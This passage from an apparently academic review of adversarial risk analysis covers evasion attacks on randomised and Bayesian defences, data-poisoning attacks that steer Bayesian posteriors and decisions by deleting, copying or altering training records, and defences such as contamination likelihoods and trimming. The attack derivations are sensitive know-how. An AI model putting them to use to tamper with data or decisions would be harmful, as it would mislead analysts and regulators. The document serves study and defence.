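This works only if the spammer faces a substantial penalty for adding words. In ACRA's spam experiment, getting a message through was worth 10 more to the spammer than having it blocked, and the penalty per word was between 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing by 10 to match the scale used here puts c between 0.04 and 0.06. If we ignore the spammer's taste for risk, the best announced filter would flag 4% of word-free mail and be right 60.5% of the time.

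The table compares four filters under different assumptions about the spammers.

| Filter | 20% add the word, whatever the filter | All know the filter, word is free | All know the filter, c uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all word-free mail | 0.648 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Flag a sixth of word-free mail | 0.608 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Pass everything | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flag all mail with the word | 0.352 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

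The random filter loses four points if the assumption about costs is badly wrong. It does better than letting every message through as long as fewer than a third of spammers have a cost below 1/6.

Randomising also works only if the spammer can't see the random draw. If he knows in advance which messages the filter will check, he adds the word only to those. The defender then catches no spam and still blocks legitimate mail, so her accuracy is 0.6 − 0.24s, or 56% at s = 1/6. He could predict the checks if he stole the code and it used a fixed random seed. The filter also fails if he can resend messages freely, because an unaltered message has a five in six chance of getting through each time.

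A Bayesian defender averages over her beliefs, which usually produces a rule that gives the same answer every time, so her uncertainty doesn't add hidden randomness of this kind. If she stores a few sampled networks and averages their predictions, a white-box attacker has those networks too.

Assuming that a spammer doesn't know the filter gives the defender no protection against one who does. If she flags all mail without the word because she thinks few spammers understand her filter, those who do will add the word. Such a simple filter is also hard to keep secret. A spammer with an account at the same mail provider can work out the rule by sending himself two messages, one with the word and one without.

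### Which rule did the simulated attackers face?

In the ACRA spam experiments, the attacker tried to lower the spam probability estimated by the ordinary filter, not the defended one. The malware test by Gallego and colleagues has the same limitation. The simulated attacker chose his alterations using smoothed probabilities from the undefended classifier, so he never optimised against the defended one, which averaged its predictions over possible original versions of the program. The defender's beliefs about him were also centred on his true values. The experiment therefore shows how well the method works when the defender's forecast of the attacker is about right and the attacker doesn't respond to the defence.

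An adaptive version would be easy to set up, at least for small changes. With 76 binary features, there are only 2,927 ways to change at most two, including changing none. A simulated attacker wouldn't need gradients, because he could run the defended classifier on each resulting input several times to average out the sampling noise, then keep the best.

The digit experiments are different because the defence is applied during training and adds no extra stage when the network is in use. An attack on the trained network is therefore an attack on the complete defence, provided the attack is strong enough to test it. That strength is hard to judge because Gallego and colleagues don't state how many steps their PGD attack took or whether it averaged over the sampled copies of the network.

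The same distinction applies to the later benchmark in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. Its 50-step attacks on networks protected during training targeted the complete defence. For the two methods that infer the original input at the time of use, the paper describes its attacks as white-box but doesn't state whether the gradients passed through the inference or only through the network behind it.

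Increasing the attack from one step to 50 lowered the mixture's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the online method's by only two. The online method may be that robust, but the small drop is somewhat suspicious because the method never uses the network's prediction for the received image itself. An alteration designed to change that prediction may therefore do little more than random noise would.

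Even an attack on the complete method could miss a real weakness if it relies on gradients. In the earlier example with two candidate originals, the closer one received e⁵⁰ times the weight of the other. A very small change to the image leaves nearly all the weight on the closer one, so the gradient is practically zero. But suppose the attacked versions of the two candidates are 5 apart. Moving the image 0.1 towards the second makes the weights equal, and moving it 0.2 gives the second nearly all the weight. If the second candidate shows a different digit, the prediction changes too. The benchmark allowed the attacker to move images by 2, so an attacker who knew the stored training images might succeed without a useful gradient.

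Testing this properly takes a lot of computation. At the speed of the online method's ordinary predictions, 50 steps through the whole method would take at least two minutes per image. Testing all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about two weeks on one graphics processor. A few hundred images would be enough to reveal a serious weakness, though.

On CIFAR-10, a comparison with Feng and colleagues supports the earlier suspicion that the attack on the Bayesian defences was weak. Feng and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 8/255, which limits the total L2 change to 1.74. Arce and colleagues later allowed an L2 change of up to 2, yet their attack left an undefended network with 44% accuracy, while Feng and colleagues' PGD attack left one with 5%. The networks differed, and the comparison assumes that both papers scaled pixels from 0 to 1, but a stronger attack would probably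 have lowered all the CIFAR-10 figures.

### Retests of related defences

Defences that involve randomness or an extra processing stage have often looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. One reason is obfuscated gradients, which Feng and colleagues describe as gradients that are zero or too uninformative for finding a harmful alteration. An attack that relies on these gradients misses harmful alterations that still exist.

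A randomised ensemble, which picks one of several classifiers at random for each input, can produce this effect. Suppose there are two classifiers, and lowering some feature by 1 fools the first while raising it by 1 fools the second. An attacker who can't see which classifier was picked can fool only one of them, so the ensemble's accuracy under attack is 50%, compared with 0% for either classifier alone. But if the two gradients are equal and opposite at the original input, an attack that starts there and follows their average never moves, and a test with this attack would give an accuracy of 100%. If a single alteration fools both classifiers, choosing between them at random doesn't help.

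*Adv-BNN*, which combines a Bayesian network with adversarial training, is the closest of these defences to the robust posterior. The original evaluation drew one random network at each step of the attack and followed that network's gradient. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the test on STL-10, a collection of colour photographs, but averaged the gradients over many draws. He also tuned the ordinary adversarially trained network, making it more robust than the original paper's baseline. The table shows accuracy in percent for two limits on the change per pixel.

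| Model | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| *Adv-BNN* | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| *Adv-BNN* trained on averaged attacks | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The ordinary network isn't random, so one kind of attack is enough to test it. Under the averaged attack, *Adv-BNN*'s seven-point lead at the smaller limit disappears, and its ten-point lead at the larger limit becomes a small deficit. Training on averaged attacks restores a slight advantage, which Zimmermann thinks could come from the choice of settings. *Adv-BNN* keeps a six-point lead on clean images, which is worth having if robustness is equal. But the averaged attack follows the average of the networks' losses, and an attack on their averaged prediction is generally stronger,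 so the true robustness may be lower.

Feng and colleagues found a related error in the tests of a Bayesian network with an added robustness penalty. The attack used the gradient of a single randomly selected network, and its settings were weaker than usual. Correcting both problems lowered accuracy on MNIST under PGD from 11% to 4% at a perturbation limit of 0.16.

Diffusion purification is closer to inference at the time of use. The purifier applies a large network dozens of times, so computing the gradient of the whole process takes a lot of memory. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), researchers in most earlier work relied on BPDA, an attack that replaces the defence's gradient with a simple approximation, and considered it the strongest adaptive attack.

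The reported robustness of DiffPure, the purifier by Nie and co-workers, has fallen as attacks have improved. *ADBM* (2024) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack as 71.29% as first published, 51.13% with the practice recommended in 2023, and 45.83% with the paper's own attack, which used the full gradient, recomputing intermediate results to save memory, and averaged over many random draws. The test covered 512 images, so the last figure is uncertain by a few points, too little to explain a drop of 25 points.

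Purifiers can do even worse when the attacker isn't restricted to the usual distance limits. In *TARO*'s (2026) tests, an attack called DiffBreak made smooth, low-frequency changes that a noise-removing network tends to leave in place. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both a DiffPure variant and a one-step purifier. The paper's own purifier held up much better, though this test used only 64 images. These results aren't comparable with the DiffPure figures above because the attacker had different limits. They still matter because a defender can't be sure that a real attacker will stay within the limits she tested.

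Simpler forms of randomness have the same weakness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. Adding random noise to the image gave 39.6% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know the defence, but only 12.1% against one who knew about the noise and averaged over two draws of it at each step. With JPEG compression, which isn't random, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. Both drops are far larger than the margins of error, which are around ten points because the test used only 60 pages.

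None of these defences forecasts the attacker's goals or costs, so we can't tell from the retests how far the ARA figures would fall. But inference at the time of use has three features that made earlier defences look better than they were: an extra stage before the classifier, random sampling, and a gradient that takes a lot of work to compute.

### Where adversarial training stands

Feng and colleagues write that only adversarial training has produced robustness results that held up over time at the usual perturbation sizes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the leading model in each category as of July 2026, with accuracies in percent.

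| Images and limit | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training, although *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a network by Bartoldson and co-workers at the top of the first category. The average CIFAR-10 model in that category reaches only 53% accuracy under attack. The newest entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect the best current methods can do.

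These are much harder tests than the digit benchmark. But the RobustBench leaderboard doesn't show that ARA training is worse than multi-step adversarial training, because the published ARA experiments used other attacks, limits and networks. RobustBench also excludes models with random outputs, which rules out inference that draws new samples for each input.

### Attackers who know less

Supporters of ARA can reply that, for many uses, a defence shouldn't be judged against an attacker who knows it fully. They can compare this standard to the assumption of common knowledge, which Gallego and colleagues reject as unrealistic. A fraudster who has never seen the bank's model can't optimise against it, and defending against an attacker who knows everything may reduce accuracy without any benefit.

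The spam example allows for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a share w of spammers know the filter and have uniform costs, while the rest never add the word. Then q = ws, and the defender's accuracy is

0.6 + 0.12s − 0.36ws²

If every spammer knows the filter, the best s is 1/6, as before. If half do, she should flag a third of word-free mail and will be right 62% of the time. If only a tenth do, she should flag all of it and will be right 68.4% of the time. So beliefs about the attackers' knowledge can be useful, provided they are accurate and allow for attackers who know the filter. If she acts on w = 0.1 but every spammer knows the filter, her accuracy is 36%.

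Worst-case protection reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel's robust models lose an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category, compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally bad, the leading robust model in the first category is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of images. On ImageNet the figure is about 16%.

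A bank that loses far more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm should accept the loss from worst-case training at a much lower attack rate. It also can't treat the attack rate as fixed, since an unprotected model attracts attackers. The defender therefore needs a forecast of attacks to choose between ordinary and worst-case training, even if the worst-case method itself doesn't use one.

### What a fair test needs

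No ARA experiment so far meets all of the following requirements. Several come from Feng and colleagues' recommendations for testing random models, and the others from the gaps described above.

- The attacker optimises against the rule actually in use, with gradients through every stage. If there are few enough possible changes, he tries them all.
- If the defence is random, he attacks its averaged prediction, and the test scores his alterations on new draws. He sees the draws themselves only if the deployed system would reveal them.
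- The tester checks that the attack works. Gradients shouldn't vanish, and accuracy should collapse when the limit is large enough. If it doesn't, the next step is to attack a fixed set of sampled networks, and then to try AutoAttack or an attack that needs no gradients.
- The comparison includes adversarial training with multi-step attacks, trained at the distance used in the test and tuned as carefully as the new method.
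- A further comparison model trains with the same amount of random noise but no model of the attacker.
- Some simulated attackers have gains, costs and limits well outside the defender's expectations, with errors that all go in the same direction. An attacker who can add words for free is an obvious choice for spam.
- The results cover unaltered inputs and several attack rates, because a defence that assumes constant attacks may do badly when they are rare.
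- Accuracy appears separately for attackers who know nothing about the defence, those who can only send queries, and those who know everything. Averaging over these groups requires a belief about how common each one is, and different defenders will have different beliefs.

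## How can tampered training data steer a Bayesian analysis?

Unlike the evasion attacks that Arce and colleagues ran on Bayesian predictive models, a poisoning attack changes the posterior, and with it every forecast and decision the defender later bases on it. Three papers from 2025 and 2026, all co-authored by Roi Naveiro, study how far a few changed records can move a posterior when the defender suspects nothing.

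### Records as weights

If the records are independent given the parameters θ, the log of the posterior is a sum with one term per record:

log p(θ|X) = log p(θ) + Σᵢ log p(xᵢ|θ) + constant

Deleting a record removes its term, and copying it makes the term count twice. Giving each record a weight wᵢ covers both cases:

p_w(θ|X) ∝ p(θ) exp( Σᵢ wᵢ log p(xᵢ|θ) )

The weighted posterior gives each training record a weight wᵢ. A weight of 1 leaves the record as it was, 0 deletes it, and k keeps k copies. The attacker chooses whole-number weights that bring this posterior close to a target. To avoid detection, he limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, Σ|wᵢ − 1|, to a budget B and caps the copies of any single record.

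The attacker can't try every option, because there are about 10¹⁷ ways to delete seven records out of 919, and each would require fitting the model again. He needs a quick estimate of how each record affects the result.

### The effect of one record

Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, supply that estimate. Let h(θ) be any quantity the attacker cares about, such as a regression coefficient, and let the weights vary continuously. Then

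∂E_w[h(θ)] / ∂wᵢ = Cov_w( h(θ), log p(xᵢ|θ) )

The proof is short. The log of the weighted posterior contains wᵢ log p(xᵢ|θ) minus the log of a normalising constant, and the derivative of that second part is E_w[log p(xᵢ|θ)]. Differentiating the density with respect to wᵢ therefore multiplies it by log p(xᵢ|θ) − E_w[log p(xᵢ|θ)]. Averaging h times this difference gives the covariance. ∎

If the parameter values that make a record likely also tend to have a high h, deleting the record lowers the average of h. One batch of posterior samples is enough to estimate the covariance for every record.

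For the mean of a normal distribution the formula has a simple solution. Suppose the records have unknown mean θ and known variance σ², and the posterior for θ has mean m and variance v. Apart from terms without θ, the log-likelihood of xᵢ is (xᵢθ − θ²/2)/σ². The covariance of θ with itself is v, and its covariance with θ²/2 is mv, so

Cov( θ, log p(xᵢ|θ) ) = v (xᵢ − m) / σ²

With a flat prior, the posterior variance v is σ²/n and the covariance is (xᵢ − m)/n. Take the ten values 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 14, whose mean is 5. By the formula, deleting the 14 should lower the posterior mean by about 0.9. Deleting it actually lowers the mean by 1, from 5 to 4, and adding a second 14 raises it by 0.82. The estimate is slightly off because the covariance is the rate of change at the current weights, while deleting or duplicating a point changes its weight by 1.

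A stronger prior makes v smaller, which reduces the influence of every record. If the defender's prior is centred on 5 and has the weight of ten extra observations, deleting the 14 lowers her posterior mean by only 0.47.

### Matching a whole posterior

The first of the three papers, by Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, gives the attacker a complete target distribution p_A(θ). He minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_A ‖ p_w), whose slope with respect to wᵢ is

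E_w[ log p(xᵢ|θ) ] − E_A[ log p(xᵢ|θ) ]

E_w averages over the current posterior and E_A over the target. The attacker should delete records that fit the current posterior better than the target, and copy records that fit the target better.

The divergence is convex in the weights, so a search over fractional weights can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. But an attacker can only add or remove whole records, so the weights must be rounded to whole numbers, which makes the attack somewhat less accurate. In a simulated regression with 100 records, some attacks ended further from their target as the budget grew beyond 40, because rounding introduced more error.

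### Altering values

Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday (2026) instead let the attacker change data values, as Naveiro and colleagues report. Their analysis covers exponential-family models with conjugate priors, in which the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. Each record x adds a summary t(x) to one parameter of the prior and 1 to another, as *Conjugate Energy-Based Models* (2021) sets out. Replacing x with x' therefore shifts the first parameter by t(x') − t(x) and leaves the second unchanged.

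In the example with ten values and a flat prior, changing the 14 to 4 lowers the posterior mean by 1, as deleting it does. Changing it to −6 lowers the mean by 2. The existing values limit how far a single deletion can move the mean, but altering a single value can move it any distance unless someone checks for implausible entries. The posterior variance here depends only on the number of records, so neither alteration affects it.

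### Aiming at a mean or a decision

Both of these methods need a target for the entire posterior, which can hinder the attacker. Carreau and colleagues analysed a trial of microcredit among 16,560 Mexican businesses to estimate the effect of credit on profits. Deleting one extreme outlier, a business that had been offered credit, would have sharply raised the estimated effect. But when the attack was limited to one deletion and given a moderate target, it chose a different record and raised the posterior mean only from −4.71 to −3.67. Deleting the outlier would also have changed the estimated noise in profits, which the target required to stay the same.

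Naveiro and colleagues therefore replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This compares two distributions by the largest difference between their averages, over all functions in a chosen class. If the class is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the attacker builds it from a few quantities h₁, …, h_m, the squared MMD becomes

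Σⱼ ( E_w[hⱼ(θ)] − aⱼ )²

where aⱼ is the average he wants for hⱼ. Everything else about the posterior is free to move. The slope for record i is

2 Σⱼ ( E_w[hⱼ(θ)] − aⱼ ) Cov_w( hⱼ(θ), log p(xᵢ|θ) )

so he can work it out from posterior samples with the covariance formula.

Attacking one coefficient alone can also shift others. In a simulated regression with 200 records and two strongly correlated predictors, the attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from 2 to 0. With a very large budget of 100 changes, the attack on this coefficient alone succeeded but also moved the second from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attack with a full target kept the second near −0.6 but lowered the first only to about 0.5. A defender with a rough idea of the second coefficient could notice the more successful attack.

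The same method can target a decision, because the expected utilities that the defender compares are posterior averages. Suppose the attacker wants the defender to choose action a instead of b. He sets

h(θ) = u(b,θ) − u(a,θ)

and pushes the average of h below zero. If there are more than two actions, he needs one such difference for each rival to a. He doesn't have to move any parameter to a particular value, only to get past the point where the defender changes her mind.

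### How few changes were enough

The table shows results on four real datasets. Carreau and colleagues ran the first two attacks, which could delete or copy records. Naveiro and colleagues ran the last two, which could only delete them.

| Data | Records | Changes | Quantity attacked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 404 | 30 | coefficient for number of rooms | 3.2 | 0.8 |
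| Mexican microcredit | 16,560 | 20 | effect of credit on profits | −4.71 | 6.28 |
| Soil along the river Meuse | 152 | 20 | effect of frequent flooding on zinc | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Radon in Minnesota homes | 919 | 7 | expected health cost for one home | 2,188 | 1,976 |

The models are all regressions with interpretable parameters, much smaller than the networks used in image classification.

In the radon example, a regulator must decide whether to order radon-reduction work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, so she orders it if the expected health cost is higher than that. The attacker is a developer who wants to avoid the work and can delete survey records only from other counties. Deleting seven records, 0.76% of the data, lowered the expected health cost below 2,000 and reversed the decision.

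Deleting data from other counties matters because the model is hierarchical. Each county has its own radon level, but the counties share parameters, so data from one county affect the estimates for the others. Most of the effect came from a lower predicted radon level for Lake County. About a fifth came from a smaller estimated spread between homes, which makes very high readings, and the high health costs that come with them, seem less likely.

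Naveiro and colleagues picked Lake County because the decision from the clean data was fairly close, which makes the result less alarming for the regulator. By her own estimate from the clean data, skipping the work on this home loses her 188, less than a tenth of what the work costs. Decisions between two nearly equally good options generally take the fewest deletions to reverse. The loss grows if she applies the same decision to thousands of homes, or if her utilities leave out something important.

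The microcredit result depends heavily on a few businesses. Before the attack, the posterior standard deviation of the effect was 6.02, and a 95% interval ran from roughly −17 to 7. Afterwards, the standard deviation was 3.22 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, just excluding zero. In this model the posterior variance is nearly proportional to the estimated noise variance, so changing 0.12% of the records must have cut that estimate by about 71%. The model assumed normally distributed profits, and so few records could hardly contribute that much of the variance if profits were normal. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from the choice of likelihood.

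Carreau and colleagues also poisoned a spam filter trained on 979 text messages. The word "your" was originally a sign of spam. After 25 changes to the training data, chosen by a simple one-step ranking, the defender was more than 90% sure that it was a sign of a legitimate message. For the word "send", ten changes were enough. A spammer who can do this no longer needs to add words that make his messages look legitimate, because the filter treats his usual words as signs of legitimacy. Attacks that also tried to keep the other coefficients from changing didn't reach 90% for either word.

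### What the attacker has to know

These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, as well as the defender's utilities if he targets a decision. He must also be able to delete or copy records before the defender sees them. This describes an insider or a data supplier better than a spammer who can only send messages.

The experiments relax only the assumption about the prior. With the house price data, Carreau and colleagues calculated attacks using one prior and tested them against defenders who used another. With 30 changes, the coefficient still fell from just over 3 to between 0.5 and 0.9. It fell less, to between 1.4 and 1.6, when the defender had a very confident prior, centred on 3.0 with a variance of 0.01.

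This agrees with the covariance formula, in which a stronger prior reduces the influence of every record. But the prior helped because its centre was close to the estimate from clean data. If it had been centred on 0, it would have held the estimate down even with clean data, and the attacker would have needed to tamper less.

### The same calculation as an audit

Statisticians may want to know how many records a conclusion depends on even when they don't suspect an attack. Broderick, Giordano and Meager studied this question before the attack papers appeared, and Nguyen and co-workers extended their method to posteriors that analysts can only sample. The analyst estimates each record's influence on the quantity of interest, ranks the records, and adds up the largest influences in one direction until the conclusion would change. Naveiro and colleagues note that their simplest attack produces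 the same ranking when it is restricted to deletions and targets one average.

Ranking the records only once can make a conclusion look too secure, as the soil data show. Frequently flooded sites had more zinc, with a 95% interval for the effect of 0.18 to 0.66. Two methods that recalculated the influences as the posterior moved brought the effect close to zero with 20 deletions, but the single ranking didn't bring it that close even with 40. Another simple approach, deleting the 20 sites that individually gave the most support to a flooding effect, left an interval of 0.05 to 0.48, still above zero. Only eight of those sites were among the 20 that the best attack deleted.

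An audit of this kind can prove that a decision is fragile but not that it is robust, because a better search might find an attack that the analyst's search missed. If she deletes seven records, refits the model and gets a different decision, she has shown that seven deletions are enough to change it, but fewer might also be enough. In the radon example, the best attack found with six deletions left the two options tied to within the simulation error, so the true minimum could well be below seven.

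Collecting more data protects the defender if the attacker can change a fixed number of records, but not if he can change a fixed share. Suppose the records are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the prior is flat, and the attacker can delete the highest 1%. With 100 records, he deletes one and typically moves the posterior mean by 0.025, a quarter of the posterior standard deviation. With 10,000 records, he deletes 100 and moves the mean by about 0.027, which is 2.7 posterior standard deviations because the posterior is now ten times narrower.

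An audit can also raise suspicion after an attack, even though it can't examine the deleted records. An attacker who makes as few changes as possible leaves the decision close to the point where it flips. After the seven deletions, the expected health cost was 24 below the regulator's threshold, and each deletion had moved it by about 30 on average. If a remaining record has similar influence in the other direction, deleting or copying that one record would reverse the decision. An honest dataset can produce an equally small margin, so the audit would give her a reason to check where the records came from, but it wouldn't prove tampering.

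## What protects a learner whose training data may be poisoned?

A defender who suspects poisoning knows the dataset T' she received but not the clean dataset T that the attacker started from. Rios Insua and colleagues handle this the same way they handle a single altered input, by treating the original as unknown and averaging over what it may have been.

### Averaging over clean datasets

If the attacker knew nothing about the parameters θ beyond what the clean data told him, the defender's posterior is

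p(θ|T') = Σ p(θ|T) p(T|T'), summed over the possible clean datasets T

Here p(θ|T) is the posterior the learner would have had without an attack. As with single inputs, the weight p(T|T') is proportional to p(T'|T) p(T).

For some simple attacks the defender can work out the average exactly. Suppose a dataset held 100 values from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, spread evenly around 0, and the attacker deleted the five highest. The remaining 95 have a mean of −0.11. If the defender knows what he did, she can average over the missing values, and the likelihood becomes

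∏ p(xᵢ|θ) × P(X > m | θ)⁵

where m is the largest value left. Survival analysis uses the same formula for patients who outlive a study. With a flat prior, it brings the estimate of θ back to about 0. But if nobody deleted anything and she still assumes that the top five values are missing, her estimate rises from 0 to 0.14, a larger error than the attack would have caused.

The learner rarely knows the attack that precisely, so she has to forecast it. Rios Insua and colleagues propose the usual ARA simulation of the attacker's decision, extended so that he also chooses changes to the dataset. They work out the details only for evasion attacks, with clean training data. Their formula also assumes that the learner could undo any attack if she knew what it was. This excludes attacks that delete records, because the remaining records don't determine the missing ones.

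Later ARA papers treat smaller problems of this kind. *An adversarial risk analysis framework for batch acceptance problems* (Ruggeri, 2021) considers a decision maker who must accept or reject a batch of items knowing only its size, while an opponent may inject faulty items or turn good ones into faulty ones. It derives optimal policies and applies them to fake reviews. *Hypothesis Testing in Presence of Adversaries* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2021) extends hypothesis testing to an adversary who alters either the data or a parameter of the process that generates them. Other papers study the attacker's side, including *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024). A hidden Markov model infers a changing state, such as whether a machine is failing, from a series of observations. None of these papers protects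 a classifier or regression trained on data that an attacker has poisoned.

The main obstacle is computation. If an attacker may have planted up to five of 100 records, there are 79 million possible clean datasets. With 1,000 simulated attackers for each, the defender would have to solve 79 billion attack problems. Each problem is also difficult, because to evaluate a change, the attacker has to predict the model the defender would train on the changed data. The defender could sample clean datasets instead of listing them all, but a simulated attack would almost never reproduce T' exactly, and accepting approximate matches would work even less well for a whole dataset than it does for one input.

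### Regression as a Bayesian game

Game theorists have also modelled a learner who is unsure what the adversary wants. In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) gave the learner a prior over the parameters of the adversary's goal and found conditions for a unique Bayesian equilibrium. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) studied the same class of games in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. Naveiro Flores adapted gradient methods to games in which the defender moves first, and tested a regression on wine data under different means and variances for the attacker's costs.

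In these games, the learner usually trains on clean data and the adversary alters the model's inputs afterwards. The games therefore show how to handle uncertainty about the adversary's aims, but they don't solve the problem of poisoned training data.

### Contamination models

The sum over clean datasets becomes easy if the defender gives up on strategy. Suppose the attacker replaces each record independently with probability ε, drawing the replacement from a distribution q. The average over all combinations of clean and planted records then factorises:

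p(T'|θ) = ∏ [ (1−ε) p(xᵢ|θ) + ε q(xᵢ) ]

With a contamination likelihood, the learner computes a product of 100 terms for 100 records, instead of a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of good and bad records. Statisticians have long used this likelihood for accidental errors. The method is fully Bayesian, and if the learner doesn't know ε, the share of bad data, she can put a prior on it.

An attacker might add five values of 10 to 95 clean values that match a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With a flat prior and the ordinary likelihood, the posterior for the mean is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true mean is five standard deviations away, so the defender is confident in a wrong estimate.

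Now let ε be 5% and let q be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A value of 10 is about 10¹⁹ times more likely to come from the attacker than from the clean distribution, so the planted values have almost no influence and the centre returns to 0.

A more careful attacker plants his five values at 2. The ordinary posterior mean then moves by only 0.1, but the planted values are much harder to spot because about two of the 95 clean values would also be above 2. The contamination model gives each of the five only a 4% chance of being planted, so they keep nearly all their influence and the centre still moves by about 0.1.

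That shift is only one posterior standard deviation here, but as with deletions, it matters more in a larger dataset. If the attacker plants 5% of 10,000 records at 2, the shift is ten posterior standard deviations.

### Tempering and coarsening

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power ζ below 1, so every record counts as a fraction of a record:

p_ζ(θ|T') ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(xᵢ|θ)^ζ

With a flat prior, tempering widens the posterior in the example but leaves its centre at 0.5. To bring the true mean within two standard deviations of that centre, the defender would have to set ζ to 0.16 and discard 84% of the information in her data.

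Miller and Dunson gave this a firmer basis in 2019 with their coarsened posterior. They assume that the observed data lie within some distance of an idealised dataset that follows the model, and condition on that instead of on the exact values. Like the ARA average, this treats the clean data as unknown, but no attacker chooses the distortion. If the distance is relative entropy and the allowed amount has an exponential distribution, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

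ζ = m / (m + n)

where n is the number of records and the defender chooses m. The records together never count for more than m records, however many she collects. With m = 100 and 10,000 records, the standard deviation stays near 0.1 instead of shrinking to 0.01. The values planted at 2 still move the centre by 0.1, but she no longer rules out the truth. Coarsening thus controls her confidence when the model is slightly wrong everywhere, but doesn't find or remove planted records.

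Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that Miller and Dunson's ideas could help in adversarial settings. They also point out that the older literature on robust likelihoods deals with random or imprecise contamination, whereas an attacker contaminates the data deliberately.

### Bounded losses and trimming

Generalised Bayesian methods use a Gibbs posterior, like the one that earlier work built from an adversarial loss, but with a loss that limits the influence of odd records. Two such losses behave differently here:

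- Huber's loss is quadratic up to a cut-off and linear beyond it, so a value at 1,000 pulls no harder than one at the cut-off.
- A density-power loss weights each record's pull by p(xᵢ|θ)^β, so the influence of a distant record fades to nothing.

*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) applies similar weights to data that arrive over time, reducing the influence of an observation that differs greatly from its prediction. The paper proves a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors with and without contamination, even when every observation in a batch is contaminated. In the normal example, the ordinary posterior has no such bound, because the divergence grows with the square of the planted value. A finite bound can still be large, and a planted value of 2 does damage even though the divergence stays well below the bound.

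Other defences try to delete the bad records. TRIM, which Jagielski and co-workers proposed for regression in 2018, fits the model to a subset of the records, selects the records with the smallest errors as the next subset, and repeats until the subset stops changing. SEVER, by Diakonikolas and co-workers, computes each record's loss gradient and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It removes the records whose gradients are outliers in that direction and fits the model again. Neither method is Bayesian. Like purification of a single input, each produces one estimate of the clean dataset and does not account for uncertainty in that estimate.

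The table shows the estimated mean when the true mean is 0. The density-power loss uses β = 0.5, and Huber's cut-off is 1.345.

| Method | Five planted at 10 | Five planted at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Tempered posterior, flat prior | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Contamination likelihood | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Density-power loss | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Huber loss | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.07 |
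| TRIM, removing five | 0.00 | 0.13 |

TRIM does worse than no defence when the attacker plants values at 2. The planted values pull the centre upwards, so low clean values end up further from it than the planted ones. TRIM removes three low clean values, two high clean ones and none of the attacker's. In this one-parameter example, SEVER ranks records by their distance from the mean, so it removes the same five.

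Discarding 40 records instead of 5 would remove the planted values and return the estimate to 0. But it would also discard so much clean data that the estimate's standard deviation would rise from 0.10 to about 0.26, making the usual random error larger than the damage from the attack.

The methods also differ in what the defender has to supply and what she gets in return:

| Method | Bayesian? | What she must choose | Guarantee |
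|---|---|---|---|
| ARA average | yes | a forecast of the attack and its size | none if the forecast is wrong |
| Contamination likelihood | yes | q, and ε or a prior for it | distant records lose influence if q has heavier tails than the model |
| Tempering, coarsening | coarsening is, tempering approximates it | ζ or m | less overconfidence, no limit on bias |
| Huber loss | only in a generalised posterior | a cut-off | a limit on the pull of extreme outcomes |
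| TRIM | no | the number of bad records | convergence, and a bound on the loss |
| SEVER | no | a limit on the share of bad records | error of order √share, if clean gradients vary moderately |

Huber's guarantee is weaker in regression than it appears. A record's influence on a slope is its limited residual multiplied by its feature value, so an attacker can still gain influence by inserting records with extreme feature values.

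### The limit on guarantees

No method can guarantee an error much below the median's 0.07 if all the defender knows is that 5% of her data may be bad. To see this, imagine two situations with unlimited data. The clean values are normal with mean 0 in the first and mean δ in the second, and the attacker supplies 5% of the records in each. He can make the two received datasets identical in distribution if

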